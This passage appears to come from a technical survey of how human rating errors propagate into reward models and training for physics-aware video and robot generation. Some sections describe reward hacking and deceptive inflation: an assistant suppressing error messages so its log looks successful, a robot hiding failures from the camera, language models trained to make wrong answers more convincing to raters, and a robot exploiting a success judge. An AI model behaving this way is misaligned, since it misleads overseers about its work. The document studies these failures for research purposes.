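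Raters' standards can also drift. In the FARPLS study, one participant changed his view of dropped cans within a single session. *PHYPROBE* argues that people rate a video relative to the others they are seeing, so the meaning of a score shifts as generators improve. A clip that earned 4 out of 5 among poor videos one year might get a 3 among better ones the next. If two raters drift together, they will keep agreeing, so the change will not be visible in their kappa.

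Ratings of real videos can reveal changes in raters' standards. Zhan and colleagues had people rate real videos in the same way as generated ones, rather than assuming the real videos deserved full marks. If a later panel gave the same recordings an average of 4.3 for physical plausibility instead of 4.8, the raters must have become stricter, because the recordings would not have changed. Preference pairs avoid some of this drift, since the rater judges both videos by the same standard.

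### Checking an automatic judge against people

Developers increasingly use AI models in place of human raters and validate the models by comparing their verdicts with human verdicts. As with reward models, this comparison measures accuracy only if the human verdicts are correct.

The 7.6-point average gap between Gemini 3.0 Pro's marks and the human marks in Donaldson and colleagues' physics study is hard to interpret for this reason, because the study has no matching figure for two human markers. Suppose that human and AI markers make independent, normally distributed errors, with standard deviations s_h and s_m. The average gap between a human and the model is then √(2/π) × √(s_h² + s_m²), and the average gap between two humans is 2s_h/√π. The same 7.6 points can have very different meanings:

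| Average gap between two human markers | Typical error of a human marker (s_h) | Typical error of the AI marker (s_m) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| 7.6 points | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 10 points | 8.9 | 3.5 |

In the last row, the model is the better marker, and most of the gap comes from human error. The calculation fails if people and models share a bias, such as giving too much credit for a well-presented derivation with a false step, because the shared error cancels out of every comparison. A physics solution has a ground truth, so researchers could also test the model on solutions with known flaws, without assuming anything about the human markers.

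Zhan's study includes a human baseline, in which one volunteer who had not helped to label or calibrate the dataset scored the test videos. On physical plausibility, the volunteer's scores correlated at 0.80 with the panel's average, compared with 0.72 for the team's automatic judge, MotionInsight, and 0.26 for GPT-5.4. The comparison somewhat favours MotionInsight because it had trained on thousands of videos scored by the same group of raters, so it could learn their habits, including any bad ones, in a way the volunteer could not. A single volunteer is also weak evidence of how well people in general would do.

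An automated judge can rank generators much as human raters do and still often disagree with them about individual clips. Cui and colleagues built a judge that combines Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with software for measuring sound. The pass rates it gave each generator had a correlation of 0.93 with the raters' pass rates, but on individual clips it matched the majority verdict only 79% of the time. Errors on single clips partly cancel when averaged over hundreds of clips, and the generators differed so much in quality that even a rough judge could rank them.

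Even the clip-level figure should be compared with a baseline. Cui's raters also judged whether the sound and picture fitted the same physical event. On prompts that asked for normal physics, about 30% of clips across the seven generators passed. A judge that failed every clip would therefore match the raters about 70% of the time. The team's judge matched them 77% of the time, and a simpler version without the sound measurements matched them 69% of the time, no better than failing every clip. If the team's judge passed clips as often as the raters did, its 77% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.45.

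Noisy human labels can also make an automated judge look worse than it is. Pothiraj and colleagues tested a judge that breaks each video into yes-or-no questions and has GPT-5.5 answer them. Its physics scores correlated with the human scores at 0.48. Some of the shortfall comes from the model, which gave the same answer as people to only 65% of the physics questions. When smoke shot sideways out of burning paper, a GPT-5 version of the judge described it as rising with a slight drift, as smoke normally does.

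A single student's physics score has a reliability of only about 0.53. Even a judge that perfectly predicted the students' shared opinion would therefore have a correlation of only about √0.53, or 0.73, with scores from one student each. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.48 by that ceiling gives 0.66. This adjustment corrects only for random disagreement, so if most raters overlook a ball that falls too slowly, a judge that also misses it will agree with them more than one that detects it.

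## How rating errors enter the reward model

Random rating mistakes mostly shrink the differences between a reward model's scores. But the scores can end up in the wrong order when raters make the same mistakes.

### Random error

Suppose a rater who never slipped would choose clip A over clip B with probability P. Real raters accidentally reverse a share ε of their answers, whatever the clips show. A label then favours A if the rater preferred A and didn't slip, or preferred B and did. The chance of a label for A is:

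P′ = (1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P) = ε + (1 − 2ε)P

If the true reward gap between two responses is 2, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that the better one is preferred as P = σ(2), or 0.88. With a rating error rate ε of 0.1, the observed preference rate P′ is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.88, or 0.80. A reward model trained to fit that rate learns a gap of ln(0.80/0.20), or about 1.4.

Larger gaps shrink more:

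| True gap | Preference without slips | Preference with 10% of labels reversed | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 68% | 0.8 |
| 2 | 88% | 80% | 1.4 |
| 4 | 98% | 89% | 2.0 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 90% | 2.2 |

At this error rate, no clip can win more than 90% of its comparisons, so the fitted reward gap between two clips never exceeds ln 9, or about 2.2. The reward model may therefore penalise a robot arm that passes straight through a table only slightly more than one that brushes against it.

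The order of the two clips survives, however. Subtracting one half from both sides of the formula gives:

P′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(P − ½)

If ε is constant and below one half, the clip that raters really prefer still wins most comparisons. At one half the labels carry no information, and above it the other clip wins most comparisons.

Random rating errors average out over more labels. But an error rate of ε multiplies the winning margin between two responses by 1 − 2ε, and the number of comparisons needed to detect a margin grows with the inverse square of its size. A close pair therefore needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as it would without errors. That is 1.6 times as many at a 10% error rate, 6 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%.

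The rule about order can fail when comparisons are sparse, though it holds for two clips that raters compare directly, and for a whole set if they compare every pair equally often. Suppose clip A is 5 points better than clip C, and clip B is 4 points better than C. Raters compare A with C directly, but they compare B only with an intermediate clip D, and D with C, with a true gap of 2 points each time. At a 10% error rate, the fitted gap between A and C is 2.1 points, while the fitted gaps between B and D and between D and C add up to 2.8. The reward model then ranks B above A, although A is 1 point better, and more labels on the same three pairs won't change that.

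### Shared error

Now suppose raters make no careless mistakes, but their idea of good physics includes how the clip looks. They score each clip as physics plus 1.5 times appearance. A plain clip with correct physics has a physics value of 1 and an appearance value of 0, so it scores 1. A good-looking clip of an impossible event has a physics value of 0 and an appearance value of 1, so it scores 1.5. Raters prefer the impossible clip with probability σ(0.5), or 62%. If they had judged physics alone, they would have preferred the correct clip 73% of the time.

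As with other shared errors, extra labels don't help. With unlimited data, the fitted gap settles at 0.5 in favour of the impossible clip.

This bias leads raters to prefer the clip with worse physics whenever its advantage in appearance is more than two thirds of the other clip's advantage in physics. If physics and appearance scores are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, ranking clips by the raters' standard puts 69% of pairs in the correct order for physics. A reward model could therefore match new ratings from the same people as closely as possible and still misjudge the physics in almost a third of pairs.

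A developer who knew how much a clip's appearance affected each physics rating could remove that bias. Estimating the effect would require separate ratings of appearance and some clips with a known physical outcome.

### Errors that depend on the clip

Real error rates probably vary from pair to pair. Raters can easily reject a cup that floats in mid-air, but they may have to guess which of two nearly identical grasps is firmer. The earlier formula still applies if ε differs for each pair. As ε approaches one half on the hard pairs, the fitted gap approaches zero. The reward model then scores a secure grasp only slightly higher than a poor one.

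When the camera hides the important detail, ε can exceed one half, as with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. Suppose raters err on 5% of pairs where the contact is visible and 60% of pairs where it is hidden. If a fifth of all pairs have hidden contact, the overall error rate is only 16%. But on a pair with hidden contact and a true gap of 2, raters prefer the better run in only 42% of comparisons, and the reward model learns to score the worse run 0.3 higher.

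Giving the reward model more information than the raters had doesn't correct their errors. A model that also receives the robot's joint positions could distinguish a real grasp from an apparent one, but training on the raters' labels would still lead it to prefer the apparent one.

### Simulated raters

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, tested how different kinds of rating error affect the training of simulated robots. Their raters were programs that knew the true reward for every step of a clip. The ideal rater always chose the clip with the higher total, and each of the others departed from that in one way:

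- One reversed 10% of its answers.
- One chose at random with the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so it made more mistakes on close pairs.
- One had a short memory and gave more weight to the end of a clip.
- One skipped pairs in which neither clip showed enough of the desired behaviour.
- One called a tie when the totals were close.

The short memory works by multiplying each step's reward by 0.9 for every step that follows it. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the weight, and the first step counts 0.6% as much as the last. A robot that stumbles at the start and then walks well would lose very little reward.

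The team trained robots on two walking tasks and two arm tasks, with ten runs per condition. They compared the true reward each robot earned with that of a robot trained directly on the true reward. Both training algorithms they tested worked fairly well with the ideal rater and with raters that skipped pairs or called ties, but often did poorly when raters could give wrong answers. On the four-legged walking task, skips and ties were more useful than a forced choice that was always correct, which is a reason to let physics raters decline a pair.

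The derivation, in which the order survives, assumes unlimited labels. The walking tasks used at most 2,000, usually one per pair, and a neural network can fit individual mistakes when it has so few examples. This could explain the poor results with 10% of labels reversed. The rater that followed the Bradley–Terry probabilities also led to poor results, even though its choices matched the reward model's assumptions exactly, so the likely problem was too much noise for the number of labels.

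### Human labels and computed labels

Simulated raters make only the mistakes that researchers program into them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues compared labels from people with labels computed from the true reward on eight simulated robot tasks. For each task, people compared 700 pairs of one- or two-second clips, taking three to five seconds per answer. The team also trained robots on 350, 700 or 1,400 computed labels.

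Depending on the task, human labels were 50% to 100% as efficient as computed ones, so in the worst case 700 human labels were as useful as about 350 correct ones. If random slips caused all of this loss, the formula for extra labels, 1/(1 − 2ε)², would equal 2, and the error rate ε would be about 15%. That figure is a rough estimate rather than a measured error rate, because shared errors or uneven coverage of the robot's behaviour could produce the same loss.

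Human labels did better than computed ones on a task with a four-legged robot called Ant. The researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this preference guided the training well. A human label that differs from the official reward may therefore be useful rather than mistaken.

The comparison is limited because each human result comes from a single training run, while the others average five. On two of the eight tasks, one of the researchers gave the ratings. The true rewards depended on distances, positions and velocities, most of which a viewer can see. The standard versions of these tasks penalise large torques (turning forces at the joints), which, according to the paper, a person watching a clip can't see directly. The results are encouraging for goals such as walking forwards, but they don't show that people can teach a robot to limit its grip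 force.

Later work suggests that human labels are also less predictable. *Uni-RLHF* (2024), which provides a rating platform and crowdsourced datasets for this kind of training, warns that final performance can vary significantly when human labels replace scripted ones. The causes it lists include the experimental set-up and the number of raters.

### A wrong model of the rater

Errors can also come from training's assumption about how people's choices reflect what they want. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how much a small error in that assumption can distort the learned reward. They studied demonstrations, in which people perform the task themselves, so applying their results to ratings requires a further inference.

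One proof shows that when actions can vary continuously, a person's behaviour can differ from the assumed rule by an arbitrarily small amount and still lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. The proof constructs a worst case in which the behaviour differs from the rule only at the actions that appear in the data, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

Under a further assumption, they prove a reassuring result. Let θ* be the numbers that define the true reward, θ̃ the inferred ones, and D the average divergence between the person's real behaviour and the assumed behaviour. Then the expected error satisfies:

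E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c)·D

The constant c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the reward. The assumption, called strong log-concavity, roughly means that once raising a reward makes an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely. The bound applies to the squared error, so halving the largest possible error requires cutting D to a quarter.

A better model of the person therefore gives a tighter guarantee, but the guarantee can still be weak. For someone with false beliefs about how objects move, the paper limits D to a multiple of the error in those beliefs. With five possible actions, rewards no larger than 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, that multiple is 1,000, so an error of 0.01 allows D to be as large as 10.

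In the team's experiments, the reward error shrank steadily as the assumed behaviour got closer to the real behaviour. One experiment used recordings of ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game where the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. A program that treated them as skilled pilots could wrongly infer that the crash site was the target. Modelling the players' actual behaviour gave a better estimate of where the pad was.

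*Human irrationality* (2021) found that assuming the wrong kind of rater did far more harm than the irrational behaviour itself. In one example, a person who plans only a few steps ahead heads for a small nearby reward without noticing a larger one further away. A program built on the assumption that the person considered both will infer that the distant reward isn't worth much more. Similarly, a reward model built on the assumption that raters saw two objects touch will treat their failure to object as approval.

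### Reward models trained on physical ratings

Most tests of reward models for physical outputs compare the models' scores with more human ratings, so they can't reveal errors that the raters share. The visual plausibility scorer in *WBench* is a recent example. Its developers trained expert raters on common guidelines and had three of them rate each of about 6,000 generated videos from 1 to 5. The developers then trained a vision-language model to predict each video's average rating.

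The model assigns a probability to each of five words, and the score is their weighted average:

score = 5p(Perfect) + 4p(Good) + 3p(Fair) + 2p(Poor) + 1p(Bad)

If the reward model gives a video a 50% chance of "Good" (4 points), 30% of "Fair" (3) and 20% of "Poor" (2), the video's score is the weighted average, 3.3. Training minimises the squared difference between this score and the raters' average. This loss is lowest when the model predicts the average rating that such a video would receive, so random errors tend to cancel, but errors that raters share remain in the model's scores.

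The scorer's predictions correlated at 0.92 with what the paper calls the ground-truth label. That label is the average of the three ratings, so the result shows only that the scorer predicts the average rating well.

WBench's own results suggest that the plausibility scorer also responds strongly to appearance. Across nine text-driven video generators, average plausibility scores have a correlation of 0.95 with an automatic measure of image quality, but only 0.46 with a separate judgement of physics and cause and effect. Part of this is intended, because the scorer's instructions cover overall appearance as well as motion. The sample is also small, and the separate judgement comes from another vision-language model, so it isn't ground truth either. Still, a developer who used the plausibility score as a reward for physics would be rewarding image quality to a large extent.

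MotionCritic, whose scores correlated only weakly with simulated fidelity, is one of the few such models that researchers have compared with a simulator.

Written physics answers are easier to check. For his multiple-choice physics system, Kapuriya adapted RRHF, a method that trains a language model directly on ranked answers. RRHF scores each answer by the probability the model gives it, and adds a penalty whenever a lower-ranked answer has a higher probability than a higher-ranked one. A mistaken ranking therefore affects the language model directly, since there is no separate reward model. Kapuriya compared performance on the questions with and without this training. This kind of test checks the chosen option against ground truth, but doesn't check the explanation.

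### Noise-robust losses

Developers can include rating errors in the training formula. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, because people make some mistakes even when the difference is extreme. Half of those random answers will be right by luck, so this is equivalent to reversing 5% of the labels:

P′ = 0.05 + 0.9P

If raters do reverse 5% of their answers, a reward model fitted with this formula recovers a true gap of 2 exactly, given enough data. If they reverse 10%, it recovers a gap of about 1.6, still closer to 2 than the 1.4 from the uncorrected formula. The correction also limits the influence of any single mistake. Under the ordinary formula, a label that contradicts a gap of 6 adds a penalty of 6.0, but with the correction the penalty can't exceed −ln 0.05, or 3.0.

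Lee and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which replaces each label of 1 with 0.95 and each label of 0 with 0.05 without changing the formula. In the earlier example, this shrinks the fitted gap further, from 1.4 to about 1.2. Label smoothing can stop a network from becoming overconfident, but it doesn't undo the effect of reversed labels. The team found only marginal gains on a walking task where 10% of the labels were wrong.

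Another approach is to choose a loss that random errors can't mislead. One such loss is 1 minus the probability the reward model gives to the rater's choice. If the loss is L for the correct label, it is 1 − L for the reversed one, so the expected loss is:

(1 − ε)L + ε(1 − L) = ε + (1 − 2ε)L

For a constant ε below one half, whatever minimises L also minimises this expression, so the errors don't change the best solution. However, this loss pushes every prediction towards certainty, so it preserves which clip is better but not how much better it is.

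A correction that assumes a constant error rate can make the reward model less accurate when the rate varies between pairs. In the hidden-contact example, the reward model learned a gap of 0.3 in the wrong direction. Correcting every pair for the average error rate of 16% would widen that gap to about 0.5.

### Filtering labels

A filter is meant to find wrong labels and remove or reverse them. *RIME* (2024) uses the reward model to do this. It keeps labels to which the reward model gives a high enough probability and reverses those to which it gives a very low one. The method works if most labels are right and the wrong ones contradict the pattern the model has learned from the rest.

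Wrong labels on close pairs are hard to find by checking them against the reward model's predictions. If the model gives one clip a 95% chance of winning, a label for the other clip stands out. If it gives one clip a 55% chance, the other still has a 45% chance, so a filter strict enough to catch a wrong label would also throw out many correct ones.

When most raters make the same error, the filter can penalize the most accurate raters, as the Dawid–Skene method can. For example, if most raters prefer attractive clips so strongly that the reward model gives an attractive but physically impossible clip a 95% chance of being preferred, the filter may reverse the label of a physicist who correctly chose the other clip.

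In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested RIME on three walking or running tasks, reversing 10% to 40% of a simulated rater's labels. In some conditions they spread the errors evenly. In others they concentrated them on pairs of similar trajectories, on pairs that the reward model scored almost equally, or on a mixture of the two. The table shows the average reward (higher is better) on two of the tasks.

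| Where the wrong labels fall | Walker, 10% wrong | Walker, 40% wrong | HalfCheetah, 10% wrong | HalfCheetah, 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly scattered | 848 | 120 | 652 | 309 |
| Similar trajectories | 777 | 360 | 585 | 270 |
| Pairs with nearly equal scores | 918 | 113 | 550 | 2 |
| Mixture of the last two | 762 | 170 | 562 | 0 |

Each figure averages five runs, and results often varied by 100 points or more between runs, so the smaller differences mean little. The drop on HalfCheetah is much too large to dismiss as variation between runs. With 40% of labels wrong, the robot still learned to run when the errors were scattered, but learned almost nothing when they fell on pairs with nearly equal scores.

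Developers often send raters the pairs that the reward model is least certain about, because a correct label there is more informative. If those pairs also look alike to people, this selection will concentrate human errors on them, even though raters don't know the reward model's scores and wouldn't target them deliberately.

Errors on similar trajectories did less damage on Walker when 40% of the labels were wrong. Li and colleagues suggest that similar trajectories usually earn similar rewards, so confusing them does little harm. Physical tasks have important exceptions, though. A grasp that holds can look almost identical to one that is about to slip, but only the first completes the task.

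The researchers also compared RIME, which filters labels, with three algorithms that don't. RIME came first in 6% of the HalfCheetah conditions, 37% of the Walker conditions and 44% of those with a four-legged robot. The researchers take these results as a sign that filtering often fails to help, but only the HalfCheetah result counts against the filter, because each method would come first 25% of the time if all four were equally good.

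The study used no human raters. Its closest substitute was vision-language models, whose mistakes tended to fall on similar images. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the smallest model mislabelled 46% of pairs, but the policy trained on its labels still did far better than one trained with the same share of random errors. A larger model mislabelled 7%, and the policy trained on its labels did worse than one trained with random errors, although that comparison rests on a single run. The error rate alone therefore doesn't predict how much harm the labels will do.

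Developers therefore need to know the error rate for each kind of pair, which they can estimate from runs with measured outcomes. They can then use even labels that are usually wrong. In the hidden-contact example, the better run won 42% of comparisons because raters erred 60% of the time. Putting both figures into the formula gives P = (0.42 − 0.60)/(1 − 1.2), or roughly 0.9, which correctly favors the better run.

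## What training against the learned reward does with rating errors

Errors in a reward model's scores do little harm as long as the policy rarely produces the affected outputs. But training makes the policy produce more of whatever scores highly, so overrated outputs become more common.

### How selection multiplies a rare error

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, where the policy generates n candidates and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Suppose 2% of a generator's videos contain a physical violation that the reward model mistakenly scores above every other video. The chosen video has this flaw whenever at least one candidate does. With 64 candidates, the probability is:

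1 − 0.98⁶⁴ = 0.73

The same calculation gives 8% for 4 candidates, 28% for 16 and 99% for 256.

This reward model could still do well in an ordinary test. If it ranks all other videos correctly, it can make mistakes only on pairs where one video has the flaw and the other doesn't, which make up about 4% of random pairs. A developer could measure 96% accuracy and then find the flaw in nearly three quarters of the selected videos.

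The result depends on the flawed videos scoring highest. If 30% of videos are correct and the flawed ones tie with them, the chosen video is flawed only about 6% of the time (2/32). A pass-or-fail reward can therefore do less damage than a detailed score that happens to rank flawed videos above correct ones.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original. Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*, give the policy that would be optimal under such a penalty:

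new probability of an output ∝ original probability × e^(r/λ)

Here r is the output's reward and λ is the strength of the penalty. If the flawed videos score 1 point more than all the others, their share rises from 2% to 13% when λ is 0.5, and to 75% when λ is 0.2.

### Overoptimisation

Overoptimisation means training so hard against a reward model that its score rises while true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using language models from the GPT-3 family. Because human labels were too expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on those labels. When they optimised language models against the smaller reward models, the gold score rose at first and later fell.

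They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the policy's probabilities have moved from their starting point. For best-of-n sampling it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.2 for 64 candidates. If d is the square root of the divergence, these formulas fit the change in gold score:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

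The constant α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors erode it. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, for example, best-of-n sampling works best at d = 2, which takes about 150 candidates, and the gain is gone at d = 4. The best-of-n formula, which the team chose using data on up to 1,000 candidates, correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more labels gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely beat chance. Penalizing the divergence had much the same effect as stopping early, although the team warns that this result may depend on the training settings.

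Random error alone does not necessarily lower quality. If a reward model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, true quality rises on average by half as much as the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to outputs unlike those the reward model learned from, in which a feature that used to accompany quality no longer does. For example, video clips with less flicker are usually better, but a frozen clip has no flicker and is still a poor video.

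Later studies extended these results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. Their answer is that the gain grows roughly as:

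√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √ln M by only 40%. The trend held even when random noise reversed 33.6% of the labels, though the fit was slightly looser.

In both Gao's and Aouad's experiments, the gold model is right by definition, so the curves don't show the effect of mistakes that human raters share. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and cite the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. If raters overlook balls that fall too slowly, a curve based on their ratings could keep rising while the physics got worse. Collecting new labels during training can correct a reward model that has drifted from its raters' opinions, but the same raters would still overlook the slow balls.

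### When the rater sees only part of the event

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens when raters can't see everything that matters. The rater watches a recording, considers what might really have happened, and judges the recording by the average value of those possibilities:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

A rater sees O(s), a recording of the real sequence of events s, and gives each possible sequence s′ a probability B. G is a sequence's true value. Ordinary RLHF assumes that the rater's choices are based on G. With unlimited comparisons, it instead learns G_obs, the average of G over the possible sequences, weighted by B. The policy therefore learns to maximise the value of what the rater believes happened.

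The rater's estimate, G_obs, is sometimes above the true value, G, and sometimes below it, so the average of G_obs − G equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. Moving from the truly best policy to the one that looks best lowers the true value and raises the estimate, so this difference grows. The rater must therefore overestimate more, underestimate less, or both.

In the first failure, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, the policy appears more valuable because it makes the rater overestimate more. In the second, overjustification, the policy gives up true value to stop the rater from underestimating it. Neither definition requires the policy to intend anything. The proof assumes the same events always produce the same recording.

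In the paper's examples, an AI assistant installs software while the rater reads a log. In the first example, the assistant can suppress error messages, so the log looks the same whether the installation failed or was never attempted.

A filmed robot could fail in the same way. In an example with invented numbers, a robot has to put a glass on a rack while one camera films the rack and the floor in front of it. The robot can approach from the front or from behind, and it drops the glass 30% of the time either way. If the glass breaks behind the rack, the rater sees only an empty rack, as if the robot had never tried. A glass on the rack is worth 10, no attempt is worth 0, and a glass broken in front is worth −10. A glass broken behind is worth −12 because nobody knows to sweep it up.

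The front approach is worth 4 on average and the rear approach 3.4, so the robot should approach from the front. But suppose the rater thinks an empty rack has only a 10% chance of hiding a broken glass. They value the empty rack at −1.2, and the rear approach appears to be worth:

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 1.2 = 6.64

Training would therefore teach the robot to approach from behind, unless the rater believed that an empty rack hides a broken glass more than 83% of the time.

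In the paper's second example, the rater can't see when the robot succeeds. The robot instead puts the glass in a cupboard and closes the door. It succeeds 90% of the time, for a value of 10, and otherwise drops the glass in full view, for −10. It can also reopen the door to show the glass to the camera, which wastes time and lowers the value of a success to 8. On average, putting the glass away is worth 8, putting it away and showing it is worth 6.2, and doing nothing is worth 0.

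When the rater sees a closed cupboard and no broken glass, they believe with probability q that the glass is inside. Doing nothing appears to be worth 10q. Putting the glass away without showing it is the best behaviour, but the robot never learns it because it appears to be worth 9q − 1, which is always less than 10q. Training favours the unnecessary demonstration if q is below 0.62 and doing nothing if q is higher.

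### When the true reward can be recovered

Lang and colleagues also asked whether a better algorithm could recover the true values from the same ratings. It would need unlimited comparisons, the correct rule for how raters choose, and knowledge of what they believe after each recording. Even then, it can recover the values (up to a constant) only if:

ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}

The first set, ker B, contains every change to the values that leaves the rater's average for each recording the same. The second, im Γ, contains every change that could come from a different reward function. If the two sets share anything except zero, at least two different goals would produce identical ratings.

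The paper's second software example meets this condition, but the first doesn't. In the first, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the ratings show only an average of the two values.

When the condition holds, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the recovered values. The team tested the idea with simulated raters in four cases where ordinary RLHF failed. An algorithm that knew the raters' beliefs found the best behaviour in three of them, though the team attributes one of those successes to luck. Real raters' beliefs are much harder to specify, so adding a second camera would often be more practical when raters judge a filmed robot.

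### Raters who accepted more wrong answers after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes a model's errors harder for people to spot. They trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Raters had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program, and the researchers compared the raters' verdicts with known results.

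The table shows how often raters accepted wrong outputs, using only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model made for the task | 41% | 65% |
| Story questions, general preference model | 47% | 70% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 30% | 48% |

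Raters approved the trained models' outputs more often, but the models were hardly more accurate. Some faulty programs passed every test the raters wrote, even though the model had never seen those tests. When the researchers trained on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled raters far less often.

Other researchers later examined the code and published a critique. During training, the language model was given only the first 482 tokens (word pieces) of stories that average about 5,000, so it usually couldn't work out the answer. The reward models weren't given the story and could score only how convincing an argument sounded. The code also cut short about 30% of the programming problems.

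The critics repeated the version with the general preference model, this time supplying the full story. They also used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Reward and accuracy then rose together. When they shortened the text again, accuracy was much lower but didn't fall during training, so the missing text can't explain the whole difference from the original result. They didn't repeat the other two versions or the tests with human raters.

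The original team replied that shortening text is common in practice. They said they had deliberately withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long source. They still describe the misleading behaviour as unintended but accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

The raters made more mistakes after the model was trained, but the experiment included no physics and is weak evidence about how large the effect would be in a better training setup. The mechanism is still relevant because a reward model that scores a physics explanation without a worked solution has a similar disadvantage.

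The programming result has a close parallel in physics. Raters who check a formula only in extreme cases would accept kQ/(d(d + L)), the incorrect expression for the charged rod discussed earlier. Training on their ratings could favour formulas that pass these checks over formulas that are correct between those extremes.

### Videos that stop moving

Several recent studies found that training on learned quality scores makes generated videos move less. The survey *Video Generation Models* attributes this to rewards that favour sharp, stable pictures. For example, Choi and colleagues trained a small version of the video generator Wan2.1 with different rewards and measured its dynamic degree, the percentage of test videos with substantial movement.

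| Training reward | Dynamic degree | Overall benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.17 | 76.02 |
| VideoAlign | 2.78 | 71.04 |
| VideoAlign and HPSv3 | 5.56 | 80.39 |
| VideoAlign, HPSv3 and a motion reward | 75.00 | 84.13 |

VideoAlign and HPSv3 are reward models based on human preferences. With both, the overall score rose even though nearly all the videos had stopped moving, so a developer who checked only that score would have seen an improvement.

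The raters may not be to blame. In *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) copied edited videos and altered the copies so that the picture changed only every second or every fourth frame. When 25 raters compared the copies directly with the originals, they preferred the original in 96% of votes when the copy changed every second frame and 98% when it changed every fourth.

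The team also had reward models compare the original with these two copies and a completely frozen one. VideoReward, which *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025) trained on people's choices between videos, gave its highest overall score to one of the three copies 76% of the time, close to the 75% expected from random choice. Its separate score for motion quality is more worrying, because it ranked a copy first 98% of the time.

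A reward model can have this fault even when raters clearly prefer the original, if the training pairs rarely differ in this way. The model may have learned that steadier clips are usually better and applied that rule to clips with missing motion. Adding pairs that differ in this way to the training data, along with a direct input for changes between frames, helped Li and colleagues build a reward model that always ranked the original first in the same test.

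In their results, training against a combination of automatic quality measures cut motion by 61% on one generator, while picking the best of several ordinary outputs caused no comparable loss. Training can lead the generator to produce new flaws, whereas selection can exploit only those already among the candidates.

An unreachable target can add to the pressure on the generator. In *CoRe* (2026), the reward model is trained alongside the generator to tell real videos from generated ones. Its output stayed near 0.55, well short of the training target of 0.9. The reward therefore kept pushing the generator at every step, and the dynamic degree fell from 68.1 to 56.9. Rewarding the generator for its score relative to real videos removed the drift.

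Training on human ratings of physics could also push a generator toward still clips, because still clips, like many from the MAGI generator, contain few visible mistakes. If each second of movement has a 10% chance of containing a visible violation, a five-second moving clip has only a 59% chance of containing none.

### Robots that satisfy the success judge

A robot can likewise earn a high reward without doing its task. Suppose an automatic judge accepts 66% of real successes and 10% of failures, as GPT-5 did in the OSCAR comparison. A robot that grasps the object half the time would earn an average reward of 0.38. Suppose the judge also accepts one particular pose, with the hand in front of the object, 80% of the time. A robot that always adopted that pose would earn an average of 0.80, more than the 0.66 it would earn by grasping the object every time.

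False rejections therefore matter as well as false acceptances. If the judge accepted 95% of real successes, a robot that grasped reliably would get more reward than one that used the pose. But grasping would have to succeed about 82% of the time to become the better strategy, so training could settle on the pose before the robot reached that level.

Repeated filtering can have a similar effect. Suppose 2% of robot segments have a flaw that always earns them the highest scores, and each new policy reproduces only the top 30%, the share that Chen and colleagues labelled good. The flaw would appear in 7% of segments after one cycle, 22% after two and 74% after three. Measuring the outcome of some runs independently between cycles could reveal the problem early.

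### Physical checks as rewards

Developers can avoid some rating errors by rewarding a measurement instead. The motion reward in Choi and colleagues' experiment uses optical flow, an estimate of how far each part of the picture moves between frames. This reward restored movement, but it doesn't measure whether the movement follows the laws of physics.

Rewarding a video for matching the optical flow of its source doesn't always preserve motion. When Li and colleagues included such a term in their reward, motion still fell by 35% on one generator and by 88% on another.

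Checks based on physical laws or simulation are more specific, but each leaves some errors undetected:

| What the reward checks | An error that would pass |
|---|---|
| The picture contains enough movement | A ball falls too slowly |
| A falling object has constant acceleration | It accelerates at half the correct rate |
| A collision conserves momentum | The balls gain energy |
| The final number is within 5% of the answer | The derivation contains a false step |
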